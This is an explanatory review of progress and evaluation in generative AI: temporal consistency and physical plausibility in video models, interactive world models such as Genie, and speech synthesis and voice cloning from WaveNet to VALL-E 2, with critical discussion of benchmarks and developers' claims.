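Native length is how much video a model makes in one generation. Extended length comes from feeding the end of a clip back into the model, and stitched length comes from joining separate shots. Companies don't always specify which length they are advertising. The lengths below are developers' own figures, not independent measurements of how long the video stays consistent.

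| Year | System | Native length | Extended or stitched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imagen Video (Google) | 5.3 seconds | – |
| 2022 | Phenaki (Google) | a few seconds | minutes, from a series of prompts |
| 2024 | Sora, as OpenAI announced it | up to 60 seconds | – |
| 2024 | Sora, as OpenAI released it | up to 20 seconds | – |
| 2025 | Wan2.1 | 5 seconds | – |
| 2025 | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 8 seconds | up to 148 seconds |
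| 2026 | PAI (Utopai Studios) | – | 3 minutes |

Native length grew only modestly in systems people could use. At the end of 2024, Sora made 20-second clips, about four times as long as Imagen Video's, but a year later Veo 3.1 still made eight seconds at a time. Total length had already reached minutes in 2022, and the quality of these longer videos has improved since then. Phenaki's were small, blurry and unstable, while Utopai offers 4K resolution. Length alone is a poor measure of progress, because any model that can continue a clip can do so indefinitely if quality is ignored.

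The claims for the newest systems are difficult to check. According to the trade news site AnimationXpress, Utopai says that PAI can render three-minute videos and help film-makers maintain continuity across shots and scenes. PAI includes multi-shot sequencing, so the three minutes are probably a series of shots rather than one unbroken take. AnimationXpress also reports Luma AI's claim that its Ray3.14 model addresses flicker, drift and inconsistency. Runway (2025) says that its Gen-4.5 model sets a new standard for temporal consistency. Gen-4.5 did lead an independent preference ranking at the time, but voters judge the clip as a whole, so it is unclear how much consistency contributed.

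*Seedance 2.0* (2026), the technical report on a leading model from the Chinese company ByteDance, finds that Google's Veo 3.1 is notably better at extending videos, although Seedance accepts more kinds of input. This finding carries more weight because it is unfavourable to ByteDance. Veo's extensions averaged 2.78 points for following the task, and 88.89% of them earned three points. Seedance handled complicated stories well when extending videos, but colours could change between the original footage and the extension, some characters went missing, and others appeared twice.

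### How tests can miss inconsistency

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the FID formula to video, using features from a network trained to recognise human actions. The network can often recognise an action from a single frame, because a racket and a net suggest tennis however the player moves. FVD is therefore biased towards the look of individual frames, and a model with sharp frames and slightly wrong motion can score better than one with softer frames and correct motion. Researchers also usually calculate FVD on short clips, so a coat that changes colour after 40 seconds may not affect the score.

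MilliVid used FVD to measure visual quality separately from consistency, and found that models with similar FVD scores differed clearly in consistency. A flat FVD score therefore can't show that temporal consistency has stopped improving.

Direct measures have a different weakness, which is that they can give a bad video a good score. VBench-Long, a version of VBench for longer videos, scores how closely a subject's appearance in each frame matches the first frame and the previous one, so a frozen picture gets a perfect score. Drift measures that compare only the start and end of a video can miss problems in between. *StreamAV-Bench* (2026), a test of video with sound, divides three minutes into six intervals and takes the difference in quality between the first and the last. If the picture deteriorates in the second minute and recovers in the third, the drift score can still be close to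 zero.

*Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) deals with this by measuring the change in identity at the end, on average, and in the worst frame. Suppose a face differs from its first appearance by 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 in four later frames. The change at the end is 0.1 and the average is 0.25, but the worst is 0.7, which is the one a viewer would remember.

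Motion also has to happen in the right place. In a fixed shot of a waterfall, the water should move and the rocks should not. *SNF-Bench* (2026) argues that a score for the whole frame can't distinguish flowing water from sliding rocks. It measures the two separately.

### Results at one minute

One-minute tests have become common in research. In a typical set-up, *Reference Forcing* (2026) compares methods on 60-second videos generated from 128 prompts, with the same starting noise for every method, and measures how closely the subject in the last 20 seconds resembles the subject in the first frame. People and a language model that can watch video also choose between pairs of results.

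*Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026) reports that two fast generators, CausVid and LongLive, kept subjects and backgrounds stable by the frame-comparison measure, but their videos had less motion. The paper's own model scored highest for motion, at 0.93, and for image quality, at 0.70. It also scored highest for consistency, at 73 out of 100, when rated by Google's Gemini, which was instructed to mark down frozen videos.

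Two generators that scored well on the older measure fell behind once videos were no longer rewarded for being still. The researchers call this a stress test rather than a full benchmark, because some of the methods in their 30-second test had no version that could run for a minute. A score of 73 is a model's rating of how consistent the videos were on average, not the percentage that were free of errors. The researchers were also rating their own system along with its competitors.

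These tests show that by 2026 researchers could compare videos longer than most 2022 models could produce at usable quality. They don't give a yearly rate of improvement. Measuring one would require testing the public systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026 on the same prompts, with people marking the second at which each video first goes wrong. The share of videos still intact after 5, 20 and 60 seconds would show whether the gains are shrinking, without an assumption of independence.

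### Objects that leave the picture

Most consistency scores track things that stay in view. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the camera turns away. Its 360 real and computer-rendered clips each have three phases. First, an object is visible while something happens to it, such as someone pouring powder. The camera then turns away while the process continues. When the camera turns back, the same object should appear in its new state.

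The tested model receives the opening frame, a written description and, if it accepts one, a camera path. A recognition program then looks for the object in the frames after its return. The score is

share of frames with a detection × average confidence of those detections

If the program finds a mug in 80 of 100 frames, with an average confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.72. But the program only checks for a mug that fits the description, so a model that replaced the original with another red mug would still score well. MemoBench therefore also uses Gemini to answer yes-or-no questions about identity, position and state in the video. People agreed with the expected answers 92.9% of the time, but that check used the real clips, and generated videos with strange faults may be harder to judge.

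Chen and colleagues tested ten recent models on MemoBench and found none that reliably kept track of objects while they were out of view. If a model barely moves the camera despite being instructed to, the object never leaves the frame and memory isn't tested, so MemoBench scores camera movement separately.

In a simpler test from *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), the camera stays still while a screen slides in front of three objects and then moves away. Seedance 2.5, a newer version of ByteDance's model, reproduced the look of this scene but did not keep the objects in place. It drew the screen too large and moved it through an area with no objects. The three objects remained partly visible beside the screen, then vanished, and reappeared when it moved away.

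The researchers' own model, the only one specially trained for such tasks, hid the objects properly and revealed them unchanged. The comparison used selected examples, but it suggests that the failure is not inherent in video generators and that suitable training can reduce it. It does not show whether the skill carries over from simple objects behind a screen to people in a crowded street.

Automatic measures can also miss changes behind an obstacle. Many of them track how each patch of the image moves from one frame to the next, so they can't follow a patch while it is hidden. *GeCo* (2025) shows this with 30 clips in which something covers part of a scene and then reveals a different object there. A motion-based measure failed almost completely to locate the change. A measure that also estimated depth could locate it, because it kept a rough three-dimensional record of the scene.

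### Continuity after a cut

After a cut, a video model can't simply continue from the previous frame. The next shot may show the same actor from behind, in different light and at twice the size, so the model must preserve the details that should stay the same. Some systems use reference pictures for this, and others generate several shots together so that the attention mechanism can link them.

Tests of this skill are recent. *PersonaShot* (2026), for example, focuses on whether people look the same throughout a story told in several shots. This is hard to measure because a face looks different when the head turns. A strict similarity score would penalise a correct change of angle, and a lenient one would accept a lookalike. Clothes, props and rooms raise the same problem, and a story can also require them to change. If a character falls into a river in one shot, their clothes should still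 be wet in the next.

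## Physical plausibility in video and interactive worlds

Physical plausibility is whether the motion in a video could happen in the real world. A video can be consistent from frame to frame and still be implausible. If a red ball rolls off a table and rises to the ceiling while keeping its colour, size and identity, a program that checks frames for consistency would find no error. Film-makers can cut around such a shot, but a robot that practises in generated video would learn to expect objects to move in impossible ways.

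### Simulated balls at unfamiliar speeds

Real footage makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a physical law or has simply seen something similar before. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) controlled everything their diffusion models learned from by making the training videos with a physics simulator. The videos showed coloured balls on a plain background, with either one ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on and bouncing apart without losing energy, or one ball flying sideways while falling. The models had 22 million to 310 million parameters and were trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips.

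Each model then received three frames, enough to work out how fast every ball was moving, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program located the balls by their colour, calculated their velocities from one frame to the next, and compared them with the simulator's:

error = average of |velocity in the generated video − velocity in the simulator|

At speeds and sizes within the training range, the models were almost perfect. For the rolling ball, the 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012, close to the tracking program's own error of 0.010 on the simulator's videos. Outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, a smaller network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

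A model that had learned the law of inertia would predict a ball's motion correctly at any speed, because the ball keeps the same speed and direction. Kang and colleagues ran further experiments to see what their models did instead. After training on only very slow and very fast balls, a model given a medium-speed ball tended to slow it down or speed it up until it resembled the training clips. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the slow and fast speeds, the model handled most of the speeds in between correctly. In another experiment, the training clips showed fast balls moving in both directions. A slow test ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames, perhaps because the model had matched it to a mirrored clip.

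The models were therefore imitating the most similar training example, with colour counting most towards similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, they turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues suggest that shape's low ranking may be why ordinary video generators often fail to preserve shapes.

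The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers tested this in a simulated world where balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, making 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations out of training and had people mark which generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Network | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
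|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Large | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | Large | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | Large | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | Smaller | 3% | 24% |

The larger sets had more clips as well as more combinations, so the table can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. It does show that scale helps when a new scene recombines things the model has seen. The experiments with unfamiliar speeds show no such benefit. But Kang and colleagues' largest network had only 456 million parameters and learned physics from cartoon shapes, so these results can't show how a commercial model trained on a vast range of real footage would behave.

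### How benchmarks score physics

Physics-IQ tests finished models on footage of real events. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A model receives either the first three seconds of a clip or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

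The scoring program marks every pixel where something moves, in both the real video and the generated one, and measures the overlap:

overlap = pixels with motion in both videos / pixels with motion in either video

If 100 pixels show motion in each video and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. One version of the measure checks only where motion happens, another also checks when, and another how much. A fourth measure is the average squared difference in pixel values. Because two real takes of the same experiment also differ, the program divides each overlap by the overlap between the two takes. For Runway's Gen-3 model, this gives

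0.201/0.678 = 0.30, 0.115/0.535 = 0.21, 0.116/0.577 = 0.20

The average is 0.24. Subtracting 0.013 for the extra pixel error leaves roughly 0.22, close to the published score of 22.8 out of 100.

Motamed and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated video from a pair. It was right only 55.6% of the time for the original Sora, barely better than guessing, which made Sora's videos the most realistic by this measure. Sora also had the lowest physics score, at 10.0. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the model versions tested. With only eight versions, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots when it should have kept the camera still, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a mistake about physics.

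Other benchmarks rely on a judge to decide whether a video looks physically possible. *VideoPhy* (2024) had people rate whether each video matched its prompt and whether it made physical sense, then used the ratings to train a model that scores new videos. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) focuses on real-world actions and adds labels for the physical rules a video breaks. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes physics among 18 dimensions of quality, alongside human motion, common sense and creativity, so a model's total score can rise without any improvement in its physics.

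*WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a simple example of judged scoring, with one point for obeying each of five rules:

- objects don't move without a force
- solid objects don't deform or distort irregularly
- liquids flow naturally
- objects don't pass through one another
- objects don't float

If a spoon sinks through a table but everything else looks right, the video scores four out of five. A video in which nothing moves could score five, whereas Physics-IQ would give it no credit for motion. But Physics-IQ compares each video with one real outcome, so it can mark down a different outcome that is also possible. Neither approach directly checks whether energy and momentum stay constant.

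### Physics-IQ scores from 2025 to 2026

*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest family of world models, which here means models that predict how a scene will change, achieved the highest Physics-IQ scores in its comparison. The table lists these scores alongside those from the benchmark's launch and Sora 2's scores from *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark.

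| Date | Model | Score from one frame | Score from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sora | 10.0 | – |
| January 2025 | Runway Gen-3 | 22.8 | – |
| January 2025 | VideoPoet (Google) | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 | 42.8 | – |
| April 2026 | Sora 2, tested again | 12.7 | – |
| June 2026 | Cosmos3-Super | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| June 2026 | Cosmos3-Super, best of several videos | 48.9 | 63.4 |

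The best score from video doubled in 17 months, and the best score from one frame nearly doubled, which rules out a plateau over the whole period. But the one-frame score rose 20 points in the first nine months and only one point in the next eight, not counting results where the model could choose among several attempts. That could be the start of a slowdown, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one run of Sora 2 and one developer's test of its own model.

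Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 to 12.7, although the product name, prompts and scoring method were the same. A further check gave 13.5, so bad luck in a single run doesn't explain the drop. Clearer prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely because the camera no longer moved when it shouldn't. A model that customers use over the internet can evidently get much worse at a test without a change of name, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons.

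Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark itself. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts, some of which described the event wrongly, and 59 showed motion unrelated to the experiment. After corrections to the prompts, videos and formula, the six models they tested scored between 25.3 and 34.8, and four of the 15 pairs of models swapped places. One of the six, Cosmos3-N, came from the same family as Cosmos3-Super and scored 29.1. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at physics, though the faults are too small to explain a doubling.

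A conference held a Physics-IQ competition in 2025, and some researchers have since designed methods to raise the score. As with FID, later gains may partly reflect adaptation to the benchmark.

### Tasks that nobody trained the model to do

Some researchers think video generators have learned much more than how to make clips. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks, from finding edges and removing backgrounds to showing which objects float. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no special training for the task. They made twelve videos per task and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 succeeded at least some of the time on a wide range of tasks, including some involving buoyancy, air resistance and reflections. Twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of the success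 rate, since a model that fails one time in five still has a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

They measured seven other tasks more carefully and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten tries, and Veo 2 solved 14%. Single-try success rates must be lower. If every maze were equally hard and the tries were independent, they would be 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. If some mazes were easy and others impossible, they could be much closer to 78% and 14%. Veo 3 is well ahead under either assumption.

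Other results were less even:

- When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 got the number right in up to 93% of cases within ten tries. Veo 2 did about as well as chance.
- In finding edges, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with ten tries, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program.
- In visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size to a new object, but did worse than chance when the change was a rotation or a reflection.
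- In completing symmetrical patterns, the wording of the prompt changed the success rate by up to 64 percentage points.

Wiedemer and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on what the model can do, because a better prompt might reveal more. They expect video models to become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text. But none of the seven measured tasks tests physics, and the evidence on buoyancy and falling objects comes from the sets of twelve videos. All the authors worked at Google DeepMind, which makes Veo, and three had helped create Physics-IQ, on which earlier models showed little grasp of physics.

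A language model may account for some of Veo's success. Google's service rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues say that this rewriting probably solved some tasks, such as the Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the image alone, so the rewriting is less likely to explain Veo's results on those tasks. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a broader objection, that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt says it falls. Physics-IQ guards against this by leaving the outcome out of the description.

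Later work has sometimes repeated the favourable claims without testing them. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for visual reasoning, says that Veo 3 can make a basketball bounce downstairs with correct gravity and momentum. An example like this shows that the model can succeed, but not how often it does.

### Worlds that respond to the user

An interactive world model generates video that a person can steer while it runs. In outline, it repeats a short cycle:

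1. The program collects the recent frames and the user's latest action, such as pressing a key to turn left.
2. The model generates the next frame from both.
3. The program shows that frame, adds it to the history and waits for the next action.

At 24 frames per second, the speed of Google DeepMind's Genie 3, each cycle has about 42 milliseconds.

An ordinary video game stores the position and speed of every object, so a chair behind the player is still in the computer's memory. A model that works only from past frames has to draw the chair again when the player turns round, and it has to estimate a thrown ball's speed from those frames. Memory errors and physics errors can therefore look the same to the player, who sees only that the chair has moved.

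The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that Genie 2 allowed only 10 to 20 seconds of interaction, while Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes at a higher resolution. Genie 3 offered a narrow range of actions and struggled to simulate interactions between several characters. DeepMind had already used it to train SIMA, a program that carries out tasks in virtual worlds, to find objects in simulated warehouses.

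DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. That implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, which conflicts with the "few minutes" Google claimed for it in 2025. The two figures may measure different things, since a session can continue after the model stops reproducing earlier places consistently. If the doubling is right, the length of reliable memory is still growing quickly, but no independent test has run both models along the same route and timed when the scene first changes.

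Genie 4 also adds sound and conversation, and lets users type changes to the scene, such as new weather or a new character. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) reports that a Gemini language model adapts these instructions to the scene and steers events between them. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash handles longer sequences by dividing a goal into steps and checking the generated frames to see whether each step worked. This may produce more sensible events without improving how well Genie 4 itself models physics, much as rewriting prompts improved images without changing the image generator.

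Google says that collisions, aerodynamics and body movements are now more accurate, but a demonstration can't show how often they go wrong. According to SMARTmania, DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects can shift during long sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Continuous interaction lasts only a few minutes, and legible writing often appears only if the user's prompt includes it.

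### Whether scale can teach physics

Supporters of scaling argue that a model can't predict the next frame well without learning how things move. They say that predicting how a glass falls, for example, requires some internal equivalent of gravity. OpenAI presented Sora in a 2024 technical report titled "Video generation models as world simulators". *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators for robotics, treats that report as an important statement of this view. Supporters often point to language models, which learned grammar by predicting text, without anyone programming the rules.

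Their best evidence is that larger and newer models make fewer physical mistakes. Physics-IQ scores have doubled, and the share of implausible videos of new object combinations fell from 67% to 10% in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. Cosmos3-Super also improves when it can choose among several videos, which suggests that a model can already generate better continuations than its first attempt, though not every time.

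Sceptics reply that a model can predict familiar scenes by copying patterns. Their strongest evidence is the balls that changed speed, because the models were almost perfect inside the training range but failed at a very simple law outside it. Motamed and colleagues describe another objection, that a model that only observes can't learn what would have happened if someone had acted differently, whereas a child can push a toy and see what happens. Interactive worlds partly meet this objection if their training data links actions to results, although the model still doesn't choose its own experiments.

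The AI researcher Yann LeCun is sceptical of predicting pixels but not of learning from video. His V-JEPA model predicts an abstract description of the missing parts of a video, so it doesn't have to guess the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Models like this can also help choose the best videos from systems that do predict pixels. The method that chose the best Cosmos3-Super videos comes from research that, as Rädsch and colleagues note, uses V-JEPA 2 to judge whether generated motion is plausible.

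Much of the disagreement depends on how often real use falls outside the training range. If training covers nearly everything that users ask for, imitating similar cases may be good enough. But the number of possible cases multiplies with each quantity that can vary. The simulated ball scenes had only two to four such quantities, such as speed and size, while a scene with ten, each at ten levels, has ten billion combinations. Supporters can argue that a model doesn't need to see them all, since training on 30 of the 70 object combinations cut implausible videos from 67% to 18%. That argument works for familiar parts in new arrangements, but not for speeds or forces outside the range in the data.

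More training video also can't supply information that the picture lacks. Kang and colleagues found that their models made plausible but wrong predictions when a ball was about as wide as a gap, because a difference of one pixel decided whether it would pass through. Friction, weight and stiffness can be just as hard to see. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests combining video generators with simulation engines that enforce physical laws. Such a system could produce correct motion even if the generator never learned the laws, so its success would not show whether generators can learn them through scaling.

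The developer of a large commercial model could run a more direct test by repeating the missing-speed experiment with real footage. It would remove every clip of one kind of event, such as objects sliding on ice, from the training data and train models of several sizes on the rest. If errors on the missing event fell steadily as the models grew, that would be evidence against the sceptics. If those errors stayed flat while errors on familiar events fell, the result from the simulated balls would hold for real footage too.

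## Voice: natural speech, cloning and conversation

Speech is a smaller problem than video. One second of it is 16,000 to 24,000 numbers, fewer than a single 256-by-256 picture, and computers produced convincing speech several years before they produced convincing pictures from captions. But a good synthetic voice needs four abilities that can improve separately:

- sounding natural, so that a listener could take the speech for a recording
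- sounding like a particular person (voice cloning)
- expressing a feeling that suits the words and the situation
- holding a conversation, which includes pausing, replying and giving way at the right moments

A navigation system only has to sound natural. An audiobook narrator also has to express the right feelings for hours, and a telephone assistant has to detect when a caller has finished speaking.

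### WaveNet, Tacotron 2 and VITS

Older speech synthesisers either joined snippets of recordings, which left audible seams, or generated speech from a statistical model, which sounded muffled. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) generated the sound wave itself. The Google DeepMind network works like an autoregressive image model but predicts sound samples instead of pixel values, at least 16,000 for each second of speech. Listeners gave its American English an average of 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.55 for real recordings and 3.86 for the best earlier synthesiser, so WaveNet halved the gap between synthetic and real speech. A version that was not given the pitch sometimes stressed the wrong word, because the network could take in only the last 240 milliseconds of sound.

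A year later, Google's Tacotron 2 nearly matched recorded human speech. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes its two networks. The first turned letters into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 80 pitch bands every 12.5 milliseconds. The second, a modified WaveNet, turned the spectrogram into sound. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for recordings of the professional speaker whose 24.6 hours of speech it was trained on.

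*Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (2021) introduced VITS, which trained every step from text to sound as one system. *CSSinger* (2024), a paper on synthetic singing, credits this design with more natural speech. But there was little room left for a large gain in naturalness. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) dates the breakthrough to Tacotron 2 and judges that it still kept up with the newest designs at the time, some of which scored only slightly higher.

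The year 2021 mattered for voice because Google researchers published SoundStream, a neural codec (an autoencoder that compresses sound). *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the design of today's speech codecs back to it. Like diffusion in 2015, SoundStream appeared before its main use was developed.

### How a language model copies a voice

A codec lets a language model handle speech much as it handles text:

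1. An encoder cuts the sound into short frames and compresses each into a list of numbers.
2. The codec replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, then uses further codebooks to encode what is left over.
3. A transformer predicts the next codebook entries from the earlier ones.
4. A decoder turns the predicted entries back into sound.

Suppose one number in the compressed frame is 0.73. If the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, the codec picks 0.5, leaving 0.23. If the next contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, it picks 0.2, leaving 0.03. Real codebook entries are lists of numbers, but the principle is the same. With eight codebooks and frames of about 13 milliseconds, a second of speech becomes roughly 600 codes instead of 24,000 samples. Mimi, a newer codec, uses 80-millisecond frames and produces only 100 codes per second.

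Google's AudioLM, which *Towards audio language modeling* (2024) calls the pioneer of this approach, combines two kinds of token. Codec tokens represent the sound of the voice and the room. Semantic tokens, which come from a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech, represent longer patterns such as words and sentences. The model was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech, according to *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023). In *AudioLM* (2022), Borsos, Marinier and colleagues report that it could continue a short recording in plausible sentences, with the same voice and rhythm, even when the speaker was not in its training data. It was trained without transcripts.

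VALL-E, the system in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), added control over the words. To copy a voice, the user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and a new text. The codec turns the recording into about 1,800 codes. One transformer takes both texts and the codes as input and predicts the coarsest code of each new frame, one frame at a time. A second transformer fills in each frame's remaining seven codes, one codebook at a time, and the codec's decoder turns the codes into sound.

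VALL-E copies a new voice without any change to its weights. In most training recordings the person speaking at the start is still speaking at the end, so a network that predicts the next sounds well has learned to continue in the same voice. A three-second sample is enough to show pitch, timbre, accent and the echo of the room, but not how the person laughs or pronounces a rare name. The model presumably fills such gaps from similar speakers in its training data. Its successor, VALL-E 2, was trained on 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people.

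### Why opinion scores stopped separating systems

The figures for WaveNet and Tacotron 2 are mean opinion scores. Listeners rate each sample from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average. Professional recordings scored only 4.58, so Tacotron 2, at 4.53, had almost no room to improve on this scale. Its margin of error was 0.066, which is larger than the gap between it and the recordings. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 11 times as many ratings.

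People could still hear a difference. In side-by-side comparisons scored from −3 to 3, Shen and colleagues found that Tacotron 2 averaged −0.27 (±0.155) against the recordings. Raters mostly blamed occasional mispronunciations. In another set of 100 sentences, the researchers counted 23 with unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) recommends such comparisons when ordinary scores are too close to the maximum to rank two systems.

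Scores from different tests are not comparable. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) studies listeners' tendency to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the quality of the samples. Because of this tendency, a system's score can fall when the organisers remove the worst competitors. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) points out that many researchers also test only isolated sentences, without a particular use in mind, so a high score may be a poor guide to how a system will sound in an audiobook or a telephone call.

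### The claim of human parity

In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft claimed the first human parity for voices that a system had not trained on. They defined parity as scoring better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Twenty American English speakers provided the human ratings, judging one sentence from each of 40 people. The word errors and the automatic similarity score come from a larger set of sentences, with the system making one attempt at each.

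| Measure | Real recording | VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, compared with the recording (−3 to 3) | 0 | +0.033 |
| Similarity to the sample, rated by people (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| Similarity to the sample, by a speaker-recognition program | 0.779 | 0.643 |
| Words that a speech recogniser got wrong | 1.6% | 1.5% |

VALL-E 2 passed by the paper's definition. The naturalness result is weak because the advantage is tiny, is reported without a margin of error, and became −0.167 in a faster version of the model. Oddly, listeners found the copy more like the sample than another recording of the same person. This can happen because people sound different from one sentence to the next, while the model imitates the same sample that the raters use for comparison. The speaker-recognition program scored the real voice higher. Compression explains nearly half of that difference, since real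 speech that had only been through the codec scored 0.715.

The sentences came from audiobooks and lasted four to ten seconds, and the Microsoft team limits its conclusion to the two collections of recordings it used. The team had no plans to release the model, which made the result hard for outsiders to repeat. The evidence supports parity for short passages of read English, but doesn't establish it for a 20-minute story or an argument.

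### The 2025 listening study

Commercial cloning has since passed an independent test of a similar kind. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with 50 native English speakers living in the UK. They took recordings of 40 people and cloned each voice with a product from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, using about four minutes of speech per person. They also made 40 generic AI voices that didn't imitate a particular person. Participants heard one sentence from each voice and decided whether it was human or AI-generated. The table shows how often they answered "human".

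| Experiment | Real recordings | Clones | Generic AI voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three together | 72% | 70% | 39% |

People could barely tell voice clones from real voices. Their accuracy works out at 52% in one experiment and 51% in the other, where guessing gives 50%. Generic synthetic voices were easier to spot but still fooled listeners about two times in five. In neither experiment did listeners judge clones more human than real voices overall, whereas in some experiments people judged generated faces more human than real ones.

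Listeners judged the same recordings of real people to be human between 62% and 81% of the time, depending on what else they heard. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made participants doubt the real voices too. A detection rate therefore depends on the mix of samples, much as an opinion score does.

The conditions also favoured the clones. The researchers regenerated any clips that had audible faults and removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made real speakers sound less human. The experiments tested whether the clones sounded natural, not whether each one sounded like its original. The researchers collected the answers in October 2024, and later products may do better.

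### Feelings, long readings and less common languages

Generated speech can sound clear and natural but have the wrong tone for the situation. "I'm fine" may express reassurance, irritation or distress, and the text alone doesn't settle which. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested whether systems get the tone right, along with other abilities, using 785,679 human ratings of 31 system configurations. They work for Hume AI, which sells voice systems but did not enter any of its own. The table gives the best score for each ability, mostly on five-point scales. Because the questions differ from row to row, the scores can be used to compare systems on the same ability, but not to compare abilities with each other.

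| Ability | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acting a role, such as a sports commentator | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.97 |
| Reading codes, data and drug names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.89 |
| Expressing emotion, sarcasm or emphasis | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.64 |
| Handling foreign phrases and ambiguous spellings | Inworld TTS-1 Max | 3.55 |
| Staying stable in long readings | Kokoro-82M | 3.54 |
| Keeping one voice while whispering, shouting and so on | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.53 |
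| Clean sound | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.37 |

The best score for clean sound is more than a point below Tacotron 2's 2017 score for naturalness. The gap reflects different listeners, questions and competing systems, not a decline in speech quality. The test also had no human recordings as a reference, so it is unclear how much higher than 3.64 a good actor would score.

No system reached the top five for all seven abilities. Some kept the voice steady partly by underplaying instructions, such as a request to scream or laugh. Others performed well in short clips, but their voices drifted or their pacing got worse during long readings. Researchers are still assembling training material for long readings, including *Emilia2* (2026) and the Russian collection *Balalaika-Longform* (2026).

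Matching the emotion of generated speech to its context remains an open research problem. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark for speech that has to suit a scene with several speakers and turns, and the *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge* (2026) set up a competition in context-aware delivery. Such tests are hard to automate. When Ayllon and colleagues asked AI models to judge expression, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's. The correlation fell to 0.25 without the tests in which the text or the instructions revealed the emotion.

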